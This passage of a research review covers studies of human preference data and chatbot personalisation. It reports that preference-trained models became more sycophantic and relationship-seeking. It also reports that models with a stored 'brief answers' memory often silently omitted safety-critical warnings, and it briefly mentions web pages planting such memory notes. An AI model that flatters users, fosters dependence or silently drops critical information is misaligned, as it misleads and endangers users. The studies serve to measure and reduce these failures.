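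In the full lists, two PRISM features have nearly the same description but opposite associations with win rate. One, described as a neutral, impersonal tone that avoids first-person opinions, goes with a win rate 5 points higher. The other, described as avoiding personal opinions and using a neutral, informational tone, goes with a win rate 8 points lower. The features must differ in some way that the descriptions don't capture. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and advise reading the underlying pairs before acting on a description.

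*What's In My Human Feedback?* reports two checks with people, which give its features moderate support. In the Community Alignment dataset, some annotators had explained their choices, and a language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair. With four randomly chosen inactive features, the figure was 33%, so about half of the matches could come from loose matching. Three outside researchers rated 47 features and found all of them easy to interpret and 41 helpful, but they judged only the sentences describing the features, not whether those sentences fitted the data.

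Overlap between features is a smaller problem. Community Alignment has one feature for prose instead of lists (−48 points) and another for prose without an outline or template (−35 points). Because each regression includes only one feature and length, both figures can reflect the same dislike, and adding them would count it twice. When the researchers put each dataset's ten strongest features into one regression, 43 of 50 across five datasets remained significant. For Inverse Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles, 28 of 50 remained significant, and none of them captured the Arena's preferences for formatting or for unsafe answers.

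The number of dimensions also depends on how many features the researchers choose. With 32 features, Community Alignment has 24 that are distinct and well described, and with 128 it has 72. The method finds contrasts that exist in the data, but it doesn't determine how many there are.

The most serious limitation is that the regression shows which features accompany a win, not which ones cause it. Responses about sustainability lost heavily in Community Alignment, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. In one example, a user who wanted ideas for a formal outfit was told to rent or buy second-hand. In another, a beginner who wanted to build a website was told to choose a host that runs on renewable energy. People were probably rejecting advice they hadn't asked for, but a reward model trained on these pairs could still learn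 to penalise any mention of sustainability, even where it matters.

The Arena regression also doesn't control for model strength. When the researchers swapped the labels on refusals, the newer and stronger models tended to lose the most points, which suggests that they refuse less often. If weaker models refuse more, part of the 31-point penalty for refusing comes from their other faults. The same could be true of the 19 points for formatting. Community Alignment avoids this problem because a single model wrote all its responses.

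Editing one feature of a response and asking people again would test cause more directly. *RewardExplainer* (2026) takes a step toward this for reward models by learning to describe their biases from counterfactual preference data, including the edited pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues. It then uses the descriptions to rewrite rejected responses as corrective training examples.

Embeddings are also unlikely to show whether an answer is correct, which is one reason Movva and colleagues removed factual tasks. *SparseRM* (2025) instead applies sparse autoencoders to the activity inside a language model. For a set of questions about truthfulness, four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement was right or wrong. This approach might help find features that describe the substance of answers as well as their style.

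### Letting people edit what a model has inferred

The descriptions in *What's In My Human Feedback?* are for developers. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) show such descriptions to the person whose preferences a model is learning, and that person can then correct them.

Their method starts from reasons instead of embeddings. A language model reads pairs of options and lists reasons to choose each one. It then condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of both ends. For each dimension, the model judges which of two options is higher, and a regression finds the corresponding direction in the embeddings. The preference model then learns one weight per dimension instead of one for each of the 4,096 numbers in the embedding.

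In the experiments, people made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw three inferences, such as that they prioritise moral integrity or aren't into action films. They could either keep or remove each inference, or move it along a five-step scale. The model's weights θ then minimise

prediction error on the choices + (λ/2) × |θ|² + (μ/2) × |θ − stated preferences|².

The second term keeps all the weights small, and the third pulls them towards what the person said. A larger μ gives the person's statements more influence relative to the choices.

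About 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas, and another 449 chose between films. The table shows how many percentage points the model's accuracy changed on choices it hadn't seen.

| Comparison | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions against the same number of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding feedback by keeping or removing inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding feedback on a five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

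Random dimensions are a weak baseline. Principal component analysis, which picks the directions in which the options vary most and uses no language-model reasoning, did as well as the named dimensions for films and less well for dilemmas. For films, the main benefit of the named dimensions is therefore that people can read them. Feedback helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, and helped less as the number of choices grew.

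Wojtowicz and colleagues also produced 15 dimensions for chatbot responses, including conciseness, structure, emotional resonance and formality, but didn't test them with participants. These dimensions capture 6% of the variation between responses, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films, and they overlap more. Some of the names also favour one side. For example, the low end of "structure" is described as chaotic, with no logical flow. An annotator in Community Alignment who preferred prose to lists would have to choose that description to express the preference.

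Participants also compared two written profiles of their preferences, one based only on their choices and one that also used their feedback. On average, they preferred the profile with feedback in every version of the experiment, with a larger margin for films than for dilemmas. They preferred it even in the version where film viewers kept or removed inferences, although feedback hadn't made predictions of their choices more accurate there. The comparison isn't exact, because participants judged profiles made with the original settings, while the accuracy figures come from settings the researchers tuned after the experiment.

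## What people say they want and what they reward

Wojtowicz and colleagues let people correct what a model had inferred about them. These corrections help only if people know which responses they will later prefer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined whether people know this by comparing the qualities they said they wanted with the responses they rated highly.

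The analysis uses PRISM, a dataset whose participants took a survey in late 2023 before talking to any model. They rated, from 0 to 100, how important it was for a model's responses to have qualities such as factuality or creativity. Participants then held up to seven conversations. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models.

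### Matching priorities to ratings

Chen and colleagues' regression predicts each rating from the features of the answer:

rating = conversation term + sum of (weight × feature) + model term + screen position term

Each conversation has its own term, so the weights come only from comparing one person's ratings of different answers to the same prompt. To test whether priorities matter, the researchers let the weight on a quality depend on its stated importance:

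weight = β + γ × stated importance

A positive γ means that people who call a quality important also reward it more. Importance is relative to a person's other priorities, because most people rated nearly everything as important. The average rating was 90 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality, but only 54 for reflecting the user's own values.

The researchers measured each quality mainly by a simple calculation on the answer's text and by other participants' ratings of the same model's answers for that quality. The table gives γ for each measure when both are in the same regression.

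| Quality | Text measure | γ, text measure | γ, other people's ratings of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Similarity to the prompt | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Well written | Not cut off or repetitive | −0.20 | 1.43 |
| Several viewpoints | Phrases such as "critics" or "on the other hand" | −0.19 | 0.94 |
| Safe | Phrases urging caution | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Factual | Numbers and capitalised words | −0.36 | 0.71 |
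| Creative | Varied vocabulary | −0.07 | 0.31 |
| Reflects the user's values | Similarity to the user's description of themselves | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Average | | 0.00 | 0.85 |

The text measures showed no consistent relation between people's stated priorities and what they rewarded, but most of these measures are poor. For example, the number of cautious phrases in an answer had almost no relation to how safe the participant thought it was. By the other measure, people who gave a quality high priority favoured models that others rated highly for it. A general preference for good models doesn't explain this, because the average γ fell from 0.93 to −0.06 when the researchers matched each priority with the ratings for a different quality.

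The agreement is still weak. It averages 0.85 rating points per standard deviation of importance, while the ratings within a typical conversation spanned 52 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that part of the advantage over the text measures may come from averaging many people's ratings, which removes noise.

### What people asked for and how they rated length

Length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the survey had no question about it. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, compared with 3.7 points for similarity to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings. Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual, but those who gave factuality high priority didn't reward length more than others did.

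The models had a cap on response length, so this result may not apply to longer answers. The median answer had 57 words, and about one in eight stopped mid-sentence. People who prefer an 80-word answer to a 57-word one may not prefer a 500-word answer to a 300-word one.

The cap probably also affected what people asked for. Chen and colleagues used keyword rules to search the comments that participants could write after each conversation, and found that 24% of participants had asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% for shorter ones. The true shares are probably higher, because an independent coder's check suggested that the rules caught only about a fifth of such requests. About a quarter of the comments they flagged contained no such request.

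To see whether these requests predicted the ratings, the researchers scored each participant by the share of their other conversations with a request for shorter answers, minus the share with a request for longer ones. For each standard deviation increase in this score, the weight on length was 0.78 rating points lower per standard deviation of length. The relation was nearly as strong (−0.68) when the score used only earlier conversations, so the requests can't simply be reactions to the answers people were rating.

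Developers can therefore learn only a limited amount about what people reward from their requests for brevity. The average weight on length is 5.6 points, and someone whose score is one standard deviation towards brevity would still reward length by about 4.8 points. The weight would reach zero only for someone who asked for shorter answers in roughly nine out of ten other conversations, which is far outside the usual range of the score.

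Oddly, whether a person made a request in a conversation had no detectable relation to the weight they gave to length in that conversation. One possible reason is that people ask for more when all the answers they see are short, whichever one they prefer.

The relative priorities people stated in the survey added no detectable information about how much weight they gave to length. To learn how long a person's answers should be, a developer would probably do better to ask about length than to ask whether the person values factual or creative responses.

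### What an average hides

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much the weight on length differs from person to person. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight was 0.23 and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people would rate a longer answer lower, other things being equal.

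The weight given to length varied as much between one person's conversations as it did between people. Length counted for more when the prompt was long or the subject controversial. Saying that someone prefers short answers is therefore incomplete, even if they usually do.

If the statistical model is right, these differences exist in the group as a whole, but they are hard to measure for an individual. The researchers estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of their conversations, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of only about 0.02. Simulations showed that a correlation this low is roughly what to expect with a median of six conversations per person.

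Personal information therefore did little to improve prediction. A model that treated everyone alike correctly predicted which of two answers a person had rated higher 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful personal information raised this accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, and adding demographic information lowered it. A more flexible model, also without personal information, was 1.11 points more accurate than the original model.

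A shortage of data per person also weakens the bolder claim by Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, that individual tastes differ enough to make a single leaderboard actively misleading for choosing a model. They ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times, then compared each user's ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.43 using Elo, a rating system from chess that updates the scores after every vote, and 0.04 using the Bradley-Terry model.

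Rankings from so few votes would differ even if everyone had the same tastes. Suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A user who votes 60 times sees each of the 20 models about six times, so the win rates in that user's votes have a standard error of about 20 points. Their correlation with the true win rates would be about

0.15 / √(0.15² + 0.20²) = 0.6.

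For a user with 25 votes, it would be about 0.43. The users in the study averaged 59 queries, so some of the gap between 0.43 and 1 may be due to taste, but much of it is probably noise.

The Bradley-Terry figure is even less informative. Both rankings use the same votes, so the drop from 0.43 to 0.04 can't come from people's preferences. Bradley-Terry estimates become unstable with so little data, which is a likelier explanation than the one Gârbacea and colleagues suggest, that the method is more sensitive to individual tastes. For example, a language model that won its only comparison can rank above one that won nine out of ten, because nothing in the data limits how strong the undefeated model might be. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the rankings from each half would have shown how much of the disagreement was noise, but the study doesn't report this test.

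The researchers also predicted each user's ranking from the topics and writing style of their prompts. For the Elo ratings, this reduced the error by 35% compared with predicting the average ranking for everyone. The test set contained only 18 users, and the researchers chose the predictor's design by its performance on them, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new users.

Personality might explain some of the differences between people. In *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025) first analysed three public preference datasets and found that no style feature had a clear effect in all three. For example, friendliness helped in one, figurative language in another and persuasiveness in the third. The datasets contain no information about the users' personalities, so the researchers also ran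 a small experiment.

Participants in the experiment used sliders to adjust nine style features of a response, each with three levels, changing one feature at a time until they had the version they liked best. This method is promising because it shows what level of a feature people prefer, which a choice between two finished answers can't show. But the experiment involved only three questions and ten people, all aged 20 to 30 and based in the UK, and 162 of the 600 choices remained after filtering.

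Chevi and colleagues report that more extraverted participants preferred less friendly and less complex responses. The study had ten participants, so this preference may reflect some other difference between the extraverts and the rest. It also tested six traits against nine style features, and two or three of those 54 tests would appear significant by chance. The researchers call the study preliminary and urge caution.

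### Training a model on each person's choices

If people differ, a model trained on one person's past choices might suit that person better than a model trained on everyone's. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested this with the people themselves. In September 2025, two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries returned to compare four versions of a Llama 3.1 model:

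- The original model with 8 billion parameters, as Meta released it.
- A pooled version, which the researchers trained on all the PRISM preferences with direct preference optimisation.
- An individual version, trained in a similar way but with a short set of numbers learned for each participant, which the system places before that person's prompt.
- A prompted version, which had no extra training but received a written description of the participant. It used either the original model or a larger one with 70 billion parameters.

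Participants didn't know which version was which. They sent the same opening prompt to all four, picked the best response, and then talked to each version before ranking and rating them. They did this for four subjects, including their emotional wellbeing, which PRISM hadn't covered.

| Version | Chosen after the first response | Final rating against the original, points | Odds of being chosen against the original | Odds predicted from length alone |
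|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | 1.46 | 1.25 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | 1.31 | 1.25 |
| Original | 22.0% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Training on preferences helped, but most of the benefit came from other people's preferences. The pooled version achieved three-quarters of the individual version's gain in ratings. The individual version still scored about 1.5 points higher out of 100, a statistically significant difference, but the two versions didn't differ significantly in the final rankings.

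The prompted version did worse than the original model, even though it had information about the user. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small models and hadn't optimised the prompts, so the result may not apply to leading chatbots.

Length accounts for much of this pattern. First responses averaged 355 characters for the two trained versions, 306 for the original and 262 for the prompted version. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. A rough calculation from these figures, shown in the last column of the table, suggests that length could explain about four-fifths of the pooled version's advantage on the log-odds scale, three-fifths of the individual version's, and nearly all of the prompted version's disadvantage.

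Kirk and colleagues' own regressions also suggest this. When they controlled for length, the individual version kept a significant advantage in first choices, final rankings and ratings. The pooled version's advantage shrank much more, and the prompted version's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant. As on the Arena, controlling for length may also remove some of the credit that longer responses deserve.

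Training also made the models more flattering. GPT-5.4 scored the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The two trained versions scored 0.50 higher than the two untrained ones on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend instead of a tool), and 0.46 higher on specificity (using concrete, tailored content).

People gave higher ratings to responses that were more specific, sycophantic or relationship-seeking, even at equal length. A one-point increase in specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by how much each trait changed after training gives about 2.2 points for specificity, 1.1 for sycophancy and 0.7 for relationship-seeking. More specific content therefore seems to have raised ratings more than flattery did, though these are associations,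 not results from experiments that varied each trait separately.

This comparison groups the two trained versions together, so it can't show whether adapting to individuals adds flattery beyond what ordinary preference training adds. Kirk and colleagues worry that traits people like in a short conversation may harm them over months or years, for example by encouraging emotional dependence, but their study didn't follow people long enough to test this.

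When participants saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. They were less consistent about particular conversations. Within the same session, the version a person rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 69% of cases. The version they spoke to first or wrote the most to was their stated favourite in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with 25% expected by chance.

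Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. These simulated users put the four versions in the same overall order as people did, but they picked the real participant's favourite only 32% of the time. They ranked the first version shown as best in 45% of cases and the last in 7%. Many tests of personalisation, including *PersonaChatBench* and *APM*, rely on simulated users. These results suggest that such users can show which system is better on average but are a poor guide to whether a system suits a particular person.

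### Remembering that someone likes short answers

Commercial chatbots usually personalise responses by storing notes about a user and adding them to later prompts. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, found that a note that someone likes brief answers can lead a model to leave out important information. The study uses 100 everyday questions, each involving a risk that the user doesn't mention. In one, a storm has cut off the power, and the user asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. The model has a note that the user has an attached garage, and a good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide.

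Five models answered each question with different notes about the user. Two other language models checked the answers for two or three critical points per question, and a point counted as missing only if both marked it missing. The table shows the share of answers that missed at least one point. The last column is for a user who had no stored preference but added "Please keep it simple" to the question.

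| Model | No stored preference | Stored: "Prefers short, simple answers" | Asked in the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16% | 64% | 51% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 9% | 27% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7% | 23% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4% | 14% | 13% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 12% | 26% |

The stored preference raised the share for every model. In 78% to 96% of these cases, neither judge saw any sign in the answer that the model had left something out. Asking for simplicity in the question had effects of similar size, so memory doesn't make the omissions worse in general. But a person who asks for a simple answer knows they have done so, whereas a stored note also applies to questions they weren't thinking about when they stated the preference.

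The answers omitted points mainly because they were shorter. Gemini's median answer fell from 482 words to 38. Cahyono combined the stored preference with notes that described the user as anxious and bad with numbers. Across all five models, such notes raised the share of answers with a missing point by 14 percentage points, but by only 3 percentage points among answers of equal length. The remaining effect came mainly from Gemini (10 percentage points) and DeepSeek (6 percentage points). Gemini's estimate is less certain than DeepSeek's because its answers with and without the notes differed so much in length that few can be compared directly.

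A short answer can still be safe. With the stored preference, Gemini answered the generator question in 23 words and still told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house, garage, windows and doors. But it didn't mention carbon monoxide, so the user wouldn't know why the distance matters. In general, the models cut optional details more than critical ones.

The stored preference also affected answers to questions that depend on the user's own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. With the preference stored, Gemini recommended an option without explaining the trade-off in 38% of answers and DeepSeek in 33%, but GPT-6 Luna in only 3%. The models almost never did this when no preference was stored. A web page can also plant such a preference in a model's notes when a user asks the model to summarize the page.

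It is unclear how much harm the omissions would cause. Language models wrote and checked the scenarios, and the only person who reviewed them was Cahyono, who isn't an expert in the subjects they cover. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and decided what to do, its plans were harmful or uninformed 22% of the time with the stored preference and 20% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. But a capable model can use its own knowledge to fill gaps that a person who has never used a generator may not be able to fill.

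Cahyono tested two remedies on a harder case, in which the model's notes described an anxious user who liked brevity and the question also asked for a simple answer. The first was an instruction to include any information that could change the user's decision, and to say so if the answer omitted details. In the second, the model listed the essential points without seeing its notes on the user's preferences, then wrote a short answer that included those points.

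| Answers missing a critical point | No remedy | Instruction | Essential points first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 58% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 47% | 31% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 37% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 26% | 26% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23% | 13% | 10% |

With the instruction, most of the incomplete answers at least told the user that something was missing. Listing the essential points first restored more of the content, because the points were chosen before the preference for brevity could influence the choice, but it required a second call to the model. Even so, every model missed critical points more often than it had without any notes about the user's preferences.
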